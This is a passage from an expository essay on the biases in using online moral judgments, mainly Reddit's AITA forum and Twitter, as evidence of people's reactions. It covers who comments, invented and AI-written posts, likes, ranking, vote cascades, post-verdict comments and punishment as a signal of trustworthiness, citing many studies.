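In Ruth's case *p* is 0.4 and *r* is 3, so the recorded share is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67 per cent. The majority flips whenever *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, which here is 1.5. A bigger thread does not help, because the number of readers cancels out.

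A researcher usually has the recorded share, *s*, and wants to recover *p*:

true share who blame = *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

If 67 per cent of a thread's verdicts blame the poster, the true share among readers is 50 per cent when *r* is 2, 40 per cent when *r* is 3, and 86 per cent when *r* is one third. Traffic figures cannot narrow down *r*. In Ruth's thread, 36 of 1,000 readers commented, but the total would have been the same if both groups had commented at a rate of 3.6 per cent.

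One reason to expect *r* to differ from 1 is that people with stronger feelings may be more likely to write. Robertson and colleagues cite research in which the people with the strongest negative feelings about a group or topic were the most likely to share negative content about it. They also discuss Bor and Petersen's argument that people are about as hostile online as offline, and that the internet mainly makes the hostile ones more visible. If so, hostile comments can accurately reflect the people who wrote them without representing everyone else well.

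*Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments* (Chen, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 people. Each person saw one of four tweets, including one that shamed a couple whose wedding had spread COVID-19, and said how they felt and how likely they were to reply to, share or like the tweet. People who felt more positive emotion said they were more likely to do all three. For anger, fear and shame, the relationship depended on which tweet they had seen. Participants were predicting their own behaviour and might have acted differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that comment threads always overrepresent anger. If readers who sympathise with Ruth are keener to reassure her than others are to scold her, *r* is below 1 and the thread understates the blame.

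Readers' values may also affect whether they comment. When asked for their main reason for visiting AITA, 43 per cent of Vice's respondents said they enjoyed considering moral scenarios privately, and just over 7 per cent said they enjoyed passing judgment. People who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they enjoyed judging others publicly. This correlation doesn't control for age or any other variable, but it raises the possibility that commenters on a mostly liberal forum are less liberal than its silent readers.

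To measure *r* directly, a researcher could ask a random sample of AITA readers to record a private verdict on each of a set of new posts and say how strongly they felt, then see which of them commented. Once *r* is known for a given kind of post, the researcher can weight the comments to correct for it.

### Which conflicts people post

The most thorough account of what people post on AITA comes from Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They collected posts from April 2018 to July 2021 and kept the 369,161 that had at least five comments, together with 11 million comments that contained a verdict. After reading about 500 posts, they drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma. Paid participants used the list to classify 5,090 posts. A language model trained on their answers then classified the rest, almost as reliably as a single human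 would have.

For each type, Yudkin and colleagues calculated the share of verdicts that condemned the poster (YTA or ESH). They gave more weight to comments with more upvotes, but counting all comments equally produced very similar results. The table shows five of the types. The percentages of posts overlap because one post can belong to several types.

| Type of dilemma | What the person may have done wrong | Share of posts | Average condemnation |
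|---|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Did something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Relational omission | Failed to do something that the other person wanted or expected | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Private emotion | Had a feeling that may be inappropriate, without showing it | 12.7% | 28.1% |
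| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Condemnation averaged 31 per cent across all posts. Readers were harshest on people who had cheated someone who trusted them (45.3 per cent) or deliberately deceived someone (43.2 per cent), and less harsh on those who had caused harm on purpose (39.2 per cent). As Yudkin and colleagues point out, people post when they are unsure whether they did wrong, so the worst cases of deliberate harm are probably missing. The figures therefore don't show that readers think lying is worse than hurting people. Broken promises like Ruth's appeared in 9 per cent of posts.

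To find out whether these dilemmas are peculiar to AITA, the team recruited a sample stratified to match the US census and asked people to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Of those recruited, 510 gave usable stories. Other participants sorted the stories by type and rated how wrong the writers had been. Across the 29 types, frequency on AITA correlated with frequency in the sample at 0.73. But the most common type was relational transgressions on AITA and unintended harm in the sample.

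The correlation shows that similar kinds of dilemma occur outside the forum, but it compares only how often each type appears, so it does not show that AITA's verdicts match the public's. Nautilus overstated the result when it reported that the follow-up had confirmed the findings apply to the general population.

Yudkin and colleagues made two other comparisons that do concern verdicts. In the first, the types of dilemma that AITA readers condemned most tended to be the ones that raters of the new stories judged most wrong, with a correlation of 0.68. But the raters were judging different stories, and averaging over a whole type can hide a lot of disagreement about individual cases.

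The second comparison used the same stories. The paid participants who classified the 5,090 AITA posts also gave their own verdicts, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the forum's. One set of judgments therefore accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in the other. Only three or four participants judged each post, so chance differences between them would have lowered the correlation. But the team had chosen equal numbers of condemned, cleared and disputed posts, which probably raised it. A correlation also does not measure differences in overall severity. If the participants had condemned every poster 20 percentage points more often than the forum did, it would still have been 0.59. The result is decent evidence that AITA users can tell worse conduct from better, but it does not show that a poster condemned by 60 per cent of them would be condemned by the same share of people elsewhere.

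### Conflicts that nobody posts

Reporting bias is the tendency of written records to overrepresent what people find worth writing about. People rarely post that a friend turned up as promised. For example, a forum's users might experience 10,000 cancelled plans and 100 ruined weddings. If one in 1,000 cancellations and one in ten ruined weddings led to a post, the forum would receive ten posts about each. A reader who counted the posts would conclude that the two are equally common, although cancellations are 100 times as common.

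Something like this probably happens on AITA. Yudkin and colleagues found that 4.2 per cent of posts were about weddings, which is probably higher than the share of everyday quarrels that are. Their sample of 510 participants does not remove the bias, because those participants also chose which story to tell and may well have chosen a memorable one.

Experience sampling gives people less choice about what to report. Researchers contact participants at intervals during the day and ask what has just happened, so dull events get recorded too. Hofmann and colleagues used this method in *Morality in everyday life* (2014) to record the moral and immoral acts that people committed, witnessed or heard about. Comparing such records with a forum's posts would show which types of conflict the forum overrepresents. A researcher without such records can at least report results for each type of dilemma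 separately, so that the results depend less on which types people like to post about.

Molly Crockett later reanalysed the experience-sampling data to compare immoral acts that people encountered online and elsewhere. Robertson and colleagues reproduce the results. People were more likely to learn of immoral acts online than in person or through print, television and radio, and the acts they learned of online made them more outraged. Robertson and colleagues infer that the acts people see online tend to be more extreme. That is plausible, but the medium might also make people angrier. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the acts were different. A study that did so would need to show people the same act in both settings.

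Robertson and colleagues contrast the amount of moral content online with how rarely moral matters come up in everyday conversation, citing Atari and colleagues' analysis of recordings of ordinary speech. Every thread on AITA is about who is to blame, so the forum may be useful for studying how people judge a conflict when asked to. But people judge one another far more often there than they do in everyday life.

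### One-sided and invented stories

Posters usually want to be told they did nothing wrong, and readers get only their account. Some posts have a damning title, such as "AITA for spraying the neighbourhood kids with my garden hose?", followed by a story that makes the conduct seem reasonable. One respondent told Vice that they enjoyed watching people bend a story to make themselves look better.

The psychologist Peter Ditto explained to Vice why this often works. People tend to blame their own bad behaviour on circumstances and other people's on character. Someone who pushes past a stranger to catch a train is thinking about being late, but the stranger just sees a rude person. An AITA post describes the circumstances as the poster saw them, and readers with the same information tend to reach the same conclusion as the poster.

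Some of the forum's patterns are hard to interpret because posters tell only their own side. Yudkin and colleagues found that readers were most lenient toward people who had failed to do what someone close to them wanted. They suggest that people worry too much about setting limits with friends and relatives. But such stories may also be easy to tell sympathetically, because the poster can explain why they were tired or busy, and the friend who needed help is not there to reply. A researcher could test this by rewriting a set of posts from the other party's point of view, without changing the events, and showing each version to different readers. If readers of Tom's version of the house move assign far more blame than readers of Ruth's, part of the leniency comes from the narration.

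Other posters make up the whole story. In *Carefully Using 'Big-but-Intimate Data'*, Reagle (2026) describes seven Reddit users whose posts he quotes at length and cites openly in his research on online advice. He classes one of them as "a probable hoaxer". Newspapers and magazines also receive made-up letters. According to Gawker's *Enjoy Obviously Fake Advice-Column Letters for What They Are*, the writer Bennett Madison revealed that at least a handful of letters to Slate's Dear Prudence column were fake. A large audience may encourage people to invent stories, and *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?* notes that AITA has been Reddit's most-viewed community since 2022.

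These examples don't show how common invented posts are, since Reagle did not choose his seven users at random and the fakes that people detect are probably the clumsier ones. But suppose 10 per cent of posts were invented. The 31 per cent average in Yudkin and colleagues' data would then imply 23 per cent for the genuine posts if readers had condemned every invented poster, and 34 per cent if they had condemned none. So an average over the whole forum could be off by several points, and a claim about a rare type of dilemma could be completely wrong if hoaxers favour that type.

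### Posts and comments written by AI

Language models have made it easier to invent a story and to tidy up a true one. Published estimates of how much Reddit text they generate vary widely, and none of the figures below is for AITA itself.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 communities from 2022 to 2024, including r/AITAH, a separate forum with a similar format. They used a detector that measures how closely a text fits the statistical patterns of machine writing. Machine-written comments were a marginal part of the total but reached 9 per cent in some communities in some months. These estimates are cautious because the researchers counted only near-certain cases. They also excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens, which made up about three quarters of those collected, so the results do not cover a typical two-line verdict.

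More recent figures for posts are higher. *r/ADHD* (2026) describes a check of 100 posts a year from a forum for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A detector flagged none of the posts from 2020 to 2023 as wholly or partly written by AI, 6 per cent of those from 2024 and 21 per cent of those from 2025. With only 100 posts, the true figure for 2025 could be from about 14 to 30 per cent, but the rise is too large to be due to chance.

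Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared communities that answer practical questions with communities for hobbies such as knitting, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of posts written by AI rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the practical communities, while comments showed no such difference. Comparing the two groups cancels out any constant error in the AI detector, but also any rise that both groups shared. If AI had come to write an extra tenth of the posts in both, the method would have shown no difference.

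Detectors also flag some human writing as AI-generated, and these errors matter most when AI text makes up a small share of a collection. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of human-written Reddit texts. If such a detector flags 3 per cent of a collection, the true share of AI text is only about 1.3 per cent, assuming it catches every machine-written text. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. But some of Vice's respondents who said they were autistic used AITA to learn about relationships, and a researcher who deletes every flagged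 text may remove a slightly larger share of autistic users' writing than of other users'.

AI-written comments are a bigger problem than AI-written posts for research on people's reactions. Readers can react sincerely to a post written by a chatbot, just as they can to an invented one, but a reply written by a chatbot may not reflect any reader's reaction. Researchers should therefore check the comments first, and can compare their results with threads from before ChatGPT's release, such as those in Yudkin and colleagues' collection, which ends in July 2021. Private surveys also need checking. Some participants in Yudkin and colleagues' follow-up used ChatGPT to produce their personal moral dilemmas, which the researchers noticed because several people submitted the same story about a birthday party.

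## Checking what likes, ranking and votes did to the text

Even if a platform's writers and conflicts were representative, its text could misrepresent people's reactions, because the platform influences what people write and which messages others see. Amplification is any process that makes some expressions more frequent, more intense or more visible than the reactions behind them. On Twitter (now X), likes may encourage people to express more outrage. Users then repost only some messages, and software puts some at the top of the feed. AITA instead has votes on comments and an official verdict.

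In the earlier formula, likes can change *w* (who writes), while reposts, ranking and votes can change *k* (what a collection keeps). Seeing what others have written may also change *p* (people's reactions).

### Likes and local norms

Expressed outrage is anger or disgust at a wrong as shown in words, whether or not the writer feels it. Other users can increase expressed outrage through reinforcement learning, where people repeat what has earned them likes, and through norm learning, where people copy how others around them write, even without being rewarded. If a platform hid its like counts, reinforcement learning would weaken, but users would still see how others write.

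In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked for both processes among 7,331 Twitter users who had posted 12.7 million tweets. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. Software trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets identified which of the users' tweets expressed outrage. A tweet counted if the user expressed a feeling such as anger, disgust or contempt in response to a perceived moral violation, and blamed someone or wanted them punished.

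The researchers compared each user's outrage each day with the likes and shares on their outraged tweets from the day before. They adjusted for how much the user tweeted, how many followers they had, and how popular their other tweets were. When feedback on outrage doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is one extra every three to five days. The effect is small, but it covers only one day. Users who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked, so the figure may understate the effect of years of likes.

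To study norms, the researchers used each user's followers and the accounts the user followed to estimate how politically extreme the user's network was. Users in extreme networks expressed more outrage than users with similar views in less extreme ones. This is only indirect evidence of norm learning, because the team could not measure outrage among the more than 27 million connected accounts, and outraged people may seek out extreme networks.

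Two experiments with 120 people each separated the processes more clearly. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an unfamiliar network. Some saw nine outraged tweets and three neutral ones, while others saw only neutral ones. They then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post, trying to get as many likes as possible. Nobody had received any likes before the first choice, so a difference between the groups at that point had to come from the feed. People who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about 5 to 1, and the others favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to 1. In the first experiment, outraged tweets then earned more likes, and both groups learned to choose them more often, though the likes had less effect on people who had seen the outraged feed.

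In the second experiment, tweets got more likes when their style matched the feed, and participants also learned to post neutral tweets when those were rewarded. Rewards therefore move people toward what a particular audience likes, which isn't always outrage.

These participants had an incentive to collect likes, and they chose between tweets that other people had written. The experiments show that people can quickly learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they change their own writing to suit an audience when they care about the subject. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured expressed outrage and did not directly measure the emotion.

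If AITA readers upvote calm, witty comments, an angry commenter could learn to sound calm, and the text would then understate their anger. A researcher can check whether people learn from votes or from the forum's norms by following individual users. If someone's comments become harsher after a harsh one wins many votes, feedback is a likely cause. If a newcomer's first comments on AITA are harsher than their comments elsewhere on Reddit, the forum's norms may be the reason, although the subject matter also differs.

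### What people pass on

Reposting can distort a collection of posts even if nobody changes how they write. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional ones. Tweets received about 20 per cent more retweets for each additional such word. Words that were moral but not emotional made little or no difference.

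The researchers called this pattern moral contagion, but it is not limited to outrage. In tweets about same-sex marriage, positive moral-emotional words predicted more retweets and negative ones fewer. In tweets about climate change, negative words predicted more. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional language also increased retweets more among people who shared the poster's politics than among opponents.

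Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of them and less in one, with no clear effect in the other three. When the team added the original study's control variables, such as the number of followers, one of the two positive results disappeared.

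Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", by counting how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In five of the six, they predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did on its own. The researchers also tried every combination of a set of defensible choices about control variables and extremely popular tweets, and found that the effect of moral-emotional words was positive, negative or absent depending on the collection and the choices. They concluded that moral contagion may well exist, but that correlations in large social media datasets are weak evidence for it.

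Members of the original team responded with more data. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study on 849,266 messages, with a plan registered in advance, and found a 15 per cent increase per word. It also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found a 12 per cent increase, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 per cent. This answers the worry that the first result was a fluke of three topics, but not the objection about correlation, because combining many correlations does not establish a causal effect.

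Some of the disagreement may come from the dictionaries. Burton and colleagues found that the dictionaries matched human judgments of moral content well in tweets about #MeToo but hardly better than chance in a collection of hate speech. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, reanalysed all nine earlier collections with a language model instead of a dictionary and found that moral content predicted more sharing in seven of them. For #MeToo, a small negative association became a large positive one. Such large changes are surprising, because the model was only slightly better than the dictionaries at recognising moral tweets, with 72 per cent accuracy against 68 to 70. The two methods may also measure different things, since a dictionary counts words and a language model can assess a whole message.

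The link between moral-emotional language and reposts also varies by topic. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, studied 189,872 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Posts with more moral-emotional language got many more reposts when the story was about a particular official's conduct, such as a police officer's, hardly any more when it was about education policy, and fewer when it was about gender-based violence. The table gives results per word, except for Li and colleagues' results, which are per word in every 100 characters.

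| Source | Topic | Change in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues (2017) | Gun control | +19% |
| | Same-sex marriage | +17% |
| | Climate change | +24% |
| Burton and colleagues | Mueller report | +28% |
| | COVID-19 | +15% (+1% with the original controls) |
| | #MeToo | −9% |
| | Brexit, 2016 US election, Women's March | No clear effect |
| Brady and colleagues (2025) | Replication | +15% |
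| | 27 studies combined | +12% |
| Li and colleagues | Conduct of individual officials | +34% |
| | Education policy | +4% |
| | Gender-based violence | −16% |

A correlation between moral-emotional words and retweets can skew a collection of tweets even if the words don't cause the retweets. Suppose half the tweets on a topic contain no moral-emotional words and half contain three, and each word goes with 12 per cent more retweets. The second half will receive 1.12³, or about 1.4, times as many retweets as the first. A collection that counts every retweet will then give moral-emotional tweets 58 per cent of the weight instead of 50. Counting each original tweet once avoids the problem. If only popular tweets are available, the researcher should measure the correlation in that collection, because the table shows that even its direction can vary.

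Mentions of political opponents predict sharing much more strongly than moral-emotional words do. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other side, such as the name of one of its politicians, was associated with about 67 per cent higher odds of a share, compared with 5 to 17 per cent for each moral-emotional word.

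A post could count as being about the other side without being hostile, as when a liberal outlet plainly announced that the House had impeached Donald Trump. The evidence of hostility comes from Facebook's reaction buttons. On posts by liberal news outlets, each word about conservatives multiplied "angry" reactions by 3.3 and laughing ones by 2.9, so readers seem to have responded with mockery as well as anger. These posts came from professional communicators, and nothing in Ruth's story about a house move gives readers a reason to take a party's side. The finding is a reason to analyse political threads separately from domestic ones.

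People may also share something for reasons other than supporting it. In a study of 24,785 online petitions, Stefan Leach and colleagues found that outrage in a petition's text predicted how widely people shared it better than how many signed it. A collection weighted by shares therefore favours what people want others to see, which may differ from what they would put their names to.

### What the feed puts first

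Many platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or spending time on them. A feed full of angry posts does not by itself show that ranking favours anger, because the user may have chosen to follow angry people.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked the effect of Twitter's ranking by comparing two feeds for each participant. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets their ranked feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

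Participants rated authors in the ranked feed as angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be rated angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological tweets. Hostility toward the other political side was also higher in the ranked feed, by 0.24 standard deviations. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* that readers tend to overestimate how outraged authors are, but participants rated both feeds, so a constant error would cancel out. Ratings by the language model GPT-4 differed in the same direction.

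Milli and colleagues also tested whether the software selected angry tweets because people wanted to see them. For each tweet, they asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the software had selected. When the researchers built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, though possibly more content that the person already agreed with. Engagement is therefore a doubtful measure of what people endorse, at least for political posts.

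The audit covers the top ten tweets on one platform in one month, and companies often change their software. Its results do not apply to Reddit, where users vote directly. But they do show why it matters how a researcher obtained the text. Ranking affects which tweets appear in a collection copied from users' feeds, but not which appear in a complete archive.

Ranking may indirectly affect the text even in a complete archive. As Brady and colleagues point out in their study of social learning, software that controls how many people see a post also affects how many likes it can get. If ranking doubled the audience for someone's outraged tweets and the likes doubled too, the study's results would predict 2 to 3 per cent more outrage from that person the next day, and the archive would include those extra tweets.

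### How early votes build on themselves

On AITA, comments compete mostly with others on the same story. As Goglia and colleagues explain, the rules ask users to upvote comments whose judgment they think is correct and to save downvotes for spam, harassment and irrelevance. If users follow these rules, a comment's score reflects how many voters agreed with it but not how many disagreed. For example, a comment that 60 readers support gets the same score whether another 40 find it outrageous or don't mind it.

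Votes also affect later votes. A comment with a few early upvotes moves up the page, where more people read it and can upvote it. This vote cascade can produce a misleading result even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose 1,000 people read Ruth's story, and 400 blame her while 600 do not. There are two comments, one labelled YTA and one NTA, and the YTA comment happens to be on top. If each reader looks only at the top comment and upvotes it when they agree, the YTA comment will get 400 votes and the NTA comment none. The forum's verdict will then be that Ruth is at fault, although most readers disagree.

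In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave some new comments on a news-sharing site a single arbitrary upvote. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25 per cent higher, on average, than comments the researchers had left alone. An arbitrary downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Since the researchers assigned the votes at random, the quality of the comments cannot explain the difference.

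On AITA, the winning comment is posted an average of 14.5 minutes into a thread. This may be because early votes attract more votes, because early comments have more time to collect votes, or because quick commenters write what most readers already think. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show the same comments to new readers in random order, with the scores hidden, and compare their votes with the forum's.

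### Commenters who arrive after the verdict

After 18 hours, the official verdict appears near the title, where new readers will almost certainly see it. Classic research on conformity suggests that they should then shift their judgments toward it, either to gain acceptance or because they assume the majority is well informed. The opposite prediction is that they will feel free to disagree, because anonymous strangers have little need for one another's approval.

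Goglia and colleagues compared these predictions in 4,695 threads that had at least 50 comments after the 18-hour mark. They measured disagreement by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*j*) log *p*(*j*)

Here *p*(*j*) is the share of judgments that carry label *j*, and the researchers rescaled the result so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means the labels are equally common. Ruth's thread, with 24 YTA and 12 NTA comments and four possible labels, would score 0.46. If another 36 people then all wrote YTA, the score would fall to 0.33.

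In the real threads, average disagreement stayed roughly level after the verdict. This is evidence against a strong rush to agree, but a weaker one would barely change the measure, because it covers all the judgments made so far. If a thread already had 1,000 judgments, split two to one, 50 unanimous new judgments would lower its score only from 0.46 to 0.45.

In a sample of 800 threads, the mix of labels in the last 50 comments before the verdict was much the same as in the previous 50, but differed from the mix in the first 50 comments after the verdict. The main change was that more people commented without giving a judgment. Goglia and colleagues also tested false cut-offs at 6 and 12 hours and found much smaller shifts, so the change is not just a steady drift as threads get older.

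Goglia and colleagues compared comments from the 12 hours before and after the verdict and found that the direction of the shift depended on the verdict. After YTA or NTA, which concern only the person who posted, newcomers were slightly more likely to give the same verdict than people who had commented just before. After ESH or NAH, which cover everyone in the story, newcomers were less likely to give it. Goglia and colleagues describe their overall result as anti-conformity, though they acknowledge that there was no collective movement in either direction. Their findings better support the more modest conclusion that not everyone conforms and that what people do depends on the verdict.

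Comments posted after the verdict also used more persuasive language, according to software that scored them on ten social dimensions. The odds of expressing trust were 91 per cent higher in comments that agreed with the verdict than in those that disagreed, and the odds of expressing support were 46 per cent higher. Commenters who disagreed more often appealed to power and to similarity, meaning shared interests or motives, but they did not use noticeably more language of conflict. A researcher who measured disagreement by looking for hostile wording would therefore miss much of it.

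None of this shows that individuals changed their minds. Only 1 per cent of users gave another judgment after the verdict, so the comparison is almost entirely between different people. People who open a day-old thread may differ from those who read new posts as they appear, and Reddit may show the two groups different comments first. Goglia and colleagues therefore do not claim that the verdict caused the shifts.

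Researchers can still split their data at the 18-hour mark. People who commented before then had not seen an official verdict, though most could have seen the leading comments. If the two periods give different results, the earlier comments are the safer guide to what readers thought of the story itself.

### Thirty-six comments, one label

Ruth's thread contained 24 comments that blamed her and 12 that did not. If the votes follow the comments, the thread receives the single label YTA, and a dataset that keeps only this label records no dissent. The share blaming her then rises from 40 per cent of readers to 67 per cent of commenters to 100 per cent in the dataset, even though nobody misreported their view.

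Collecting more threads does not recover the dissent. A hundred stories like Ruth's would produce a hundred YTA labels, and anyone counting those labels would conclude that readers all agreed.

A label may not represent a majority. Suppose that 10 of the 24 critical commenters thought Tom had also behaved badly and wrote ESH. The count would be 14 YTA, 12 NTA and 10 ESH. If every comment received the same number of votes and the forum added up the votes for each label, the verdict would be YTA, although 22 of the 36 commenters had written something else. The label would also not show that 10 people blamed Tom.

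On the real forum, reducing each thread to one label usually favours the person telling the story. Readers condemned posters in 31 per cent of verdicts in Yudkin and colleagues' data, but only 16 per cent of the official labels in the later bot records were YTA. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different years and the first includes ESH. Still, one would expect a gap like this when the label omits each thread's minority verdicts.

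The official labels alone can show which verdict won on the forum, but not by how much, so a dataset should also keep the number of comments for each verdict, along with their times and scores. The counts show how commenters split, the times allow a comparison of early and late comments, and the scores show whether voters agreed with commenters.

### When other people's condemnation changes the reaction

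In the cases described so far, the platform changed what people wrote, saw or saved without changing the reader's reaction. But reading that others condemn an act may make a person angrier about it.

In *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017) tested whether people in Japan feel more outrage at an act when they think others condemn it. They gave 237 students short descriptions of misconduct, such as downloading films illegally or wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. Students who thought that more of the public would condemn an act tended to report more outrage at it, even after the researchers adjusted for how widely the other students expected people to condemn it. In a separate survey, 687 people recalled a real offence they had witnessed, and the same pattern appeared more weakly. Neither result shows whether the outrage or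 the belief that others condemned the act came first, since angry people may assume that everyone else is angry too.

The remaining study was an experiment in which 102 students considered six mild offences. For some offences, they read that the vast majority of earlier participants had found the act "extremely bad", and for others that most had found it "not terribly bad". Although the experimenter told them not to conform, the students reported more outrage and were more willing to fine the offender when they believed that others condemned the act. The effect on outrage was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation, and there was no clear effect on disgust or on empathy for the offender.

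This is limited evidence from one small group of students, who rated their own feelings and may have guessed what the researchers expected. These six offences, like the others in the first study, also had no readily identifiable victim, whereas Tom is easy to picture carrying boxes. But the result fits Smith's view that hearing others condemn an act strengthens one's own reaction. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that seeing how the forum had divided weakened some readers' judgments. Milli and colleagues' participants, too, reported feeling angrier after reading tweets from the ranked feed than from the chronological one, but the two feeds showed different tweets, so the content alone could explain the difference.

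If the effect is real, some of the extra anger in a thread is sincere. Suppose a reader is mildly annoyed with Ruth, reads 24 comments condemning her, becomes angry and writes "I'd be furious". The comment accurately reports what the reader now feels, but not how they reacted to the story alone. Another reader might write the same words without feeling angry, having learned that such comments win votes. Brady and colleagues raise the possibility that platforms could separate expressing outrage from feeling it, so that people keep posting outrage after they have tired of the emotion.

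To correct for the first reader, a researcher needs to know the person's private reaction before they opened the comments, and for the second, what the person felt while writing. The sentimentalist theory being applied determines whether the first reader's mild annoyance or later anger counts.

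## Allowing for writers who address an audience

People adjust what they say to their audience even where nobody can like, share or rank it. Someone who blames Ruth in a comment also reveals something about themselves to readers, perhaps that they keep their own promises. Signalling is expressing a judgment in a way that informs others about one's character or loyalties, intentionally or not. A judgment is strategic if its effect on an audience helps explain why the person made it. Strategic judgments can still be sincere, so a researcher has to ask separately whether an audience changed what people wrote and whether those people believed what they wrote.

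### Why condemning someone can earn trust

Third-party punishment means punishing someone for wronging somebody else. It can cost the punisher money or provoke retaliation, while much of the benefit goes to other people. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) explains it as a way of earning trust.

Suppose Maya tells her friends that Ruth treated Tom badly, which could start a quarrel with Ruth. Leo, who is looking for a flatmate, hears about it. He wants to know whether Maya is reliable but cannot observe this directly.

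In the model, trustworthy people benefit from cooperating when someone trusts them, and exploitative people benefit from cheating. People sometimes lose less by punishing than they would gain from being chosen as a partner. The key assumption is that this happens more often for trustworthy people, and Jordan and colleagues give two reasons for it. Whatever makes trustworthiness beneficial, such as victims who return favours, also rewards people for preventing harm to others. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation. If people punish only when they would gain more than they lose, punishers will be trustworthy more often than non-punishers, and Leo does well to prefer them.

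For example, suppose that 50 people in 100 are trustworthy. Choosing one of them gains Leo one point, and choosing an exploitative person loses him two. Punishing is cheap for 40 per cent of the trustworthy and 10 per cent of the exploitative. Helping the victim is a better signal, because it is cheap for 80 per cent of the trustworthy and 10 per cent of the exploitative. If the two costs vary independently, Leo's prospects are:

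| What Leo sees | Trustworthy people | Exploitative people | Leo's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes, when nobody could help | 20 | 5 | +0.4 |
| Punishes but does not help, when both were possible | 4 | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| Helps but does not punish, when both were possible | 24 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

When nobody could help, Leo should trust someone who punishes. But when Maya could have carried boxes for Tom and only criticised Ruth, her failure to help outweighs the criticism in Leo's decision about whether to trust her. Leo then does best to ignore punishment and judge people by whether they help, which removes the reputational reason to punish.

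Jordan and colleagues tested this online with real money. Participants could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share with another stranger. A second participant, who knew what the first had done, then decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the first participant chose how much to return.

When punishing was the only signal, 41 per cent punished. Punishers received 16 percentage points more of the second participant's money than non-punishers, and returned 8 points more of what they received. When participants could also help, only 30 per cent punished. Punishers then received 4 points more than non-punishers and returned no larger a share. Helpers received 37 points more and returned 22 points more, so people were right to trust them.

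People reading AITA cannot carry Tom's boxes, so they have fewer ways to show that they are good friends. The model therefore gives a reason to expect more condemnation on a forum than among people who could help, though the experiment did not test this. Commenting also takes much less sacrifice than punishing someone in the game. If everyone can condemn Ruth equally easily, doing so is weak evidence of who is trustworthy. Criticising a friend or contradicting a hostile thread is harder, and is probably a better signal.

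### Judging in front of other people

An experiment can show whether people punish more when they are watched without showing why. In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) gave 87 students $10 each and showed them a real move from a game. One player had cooperated. The other could have cooperated too, which would have left each with $25, but had cheated and taken $30, leaving the first with nothing. Students could keep their $10 or spend some of it to reduce the cheat's winnings by $3 for every dollar spent.

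| Who would know the student's decision | Share who punished | Average spent | Rated anger (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 | 1.86 |
| The experimenter | 65% | $2.54 | 2.45 |
| The experimenters and the other students | 67% | $3.17 | 2.39 |

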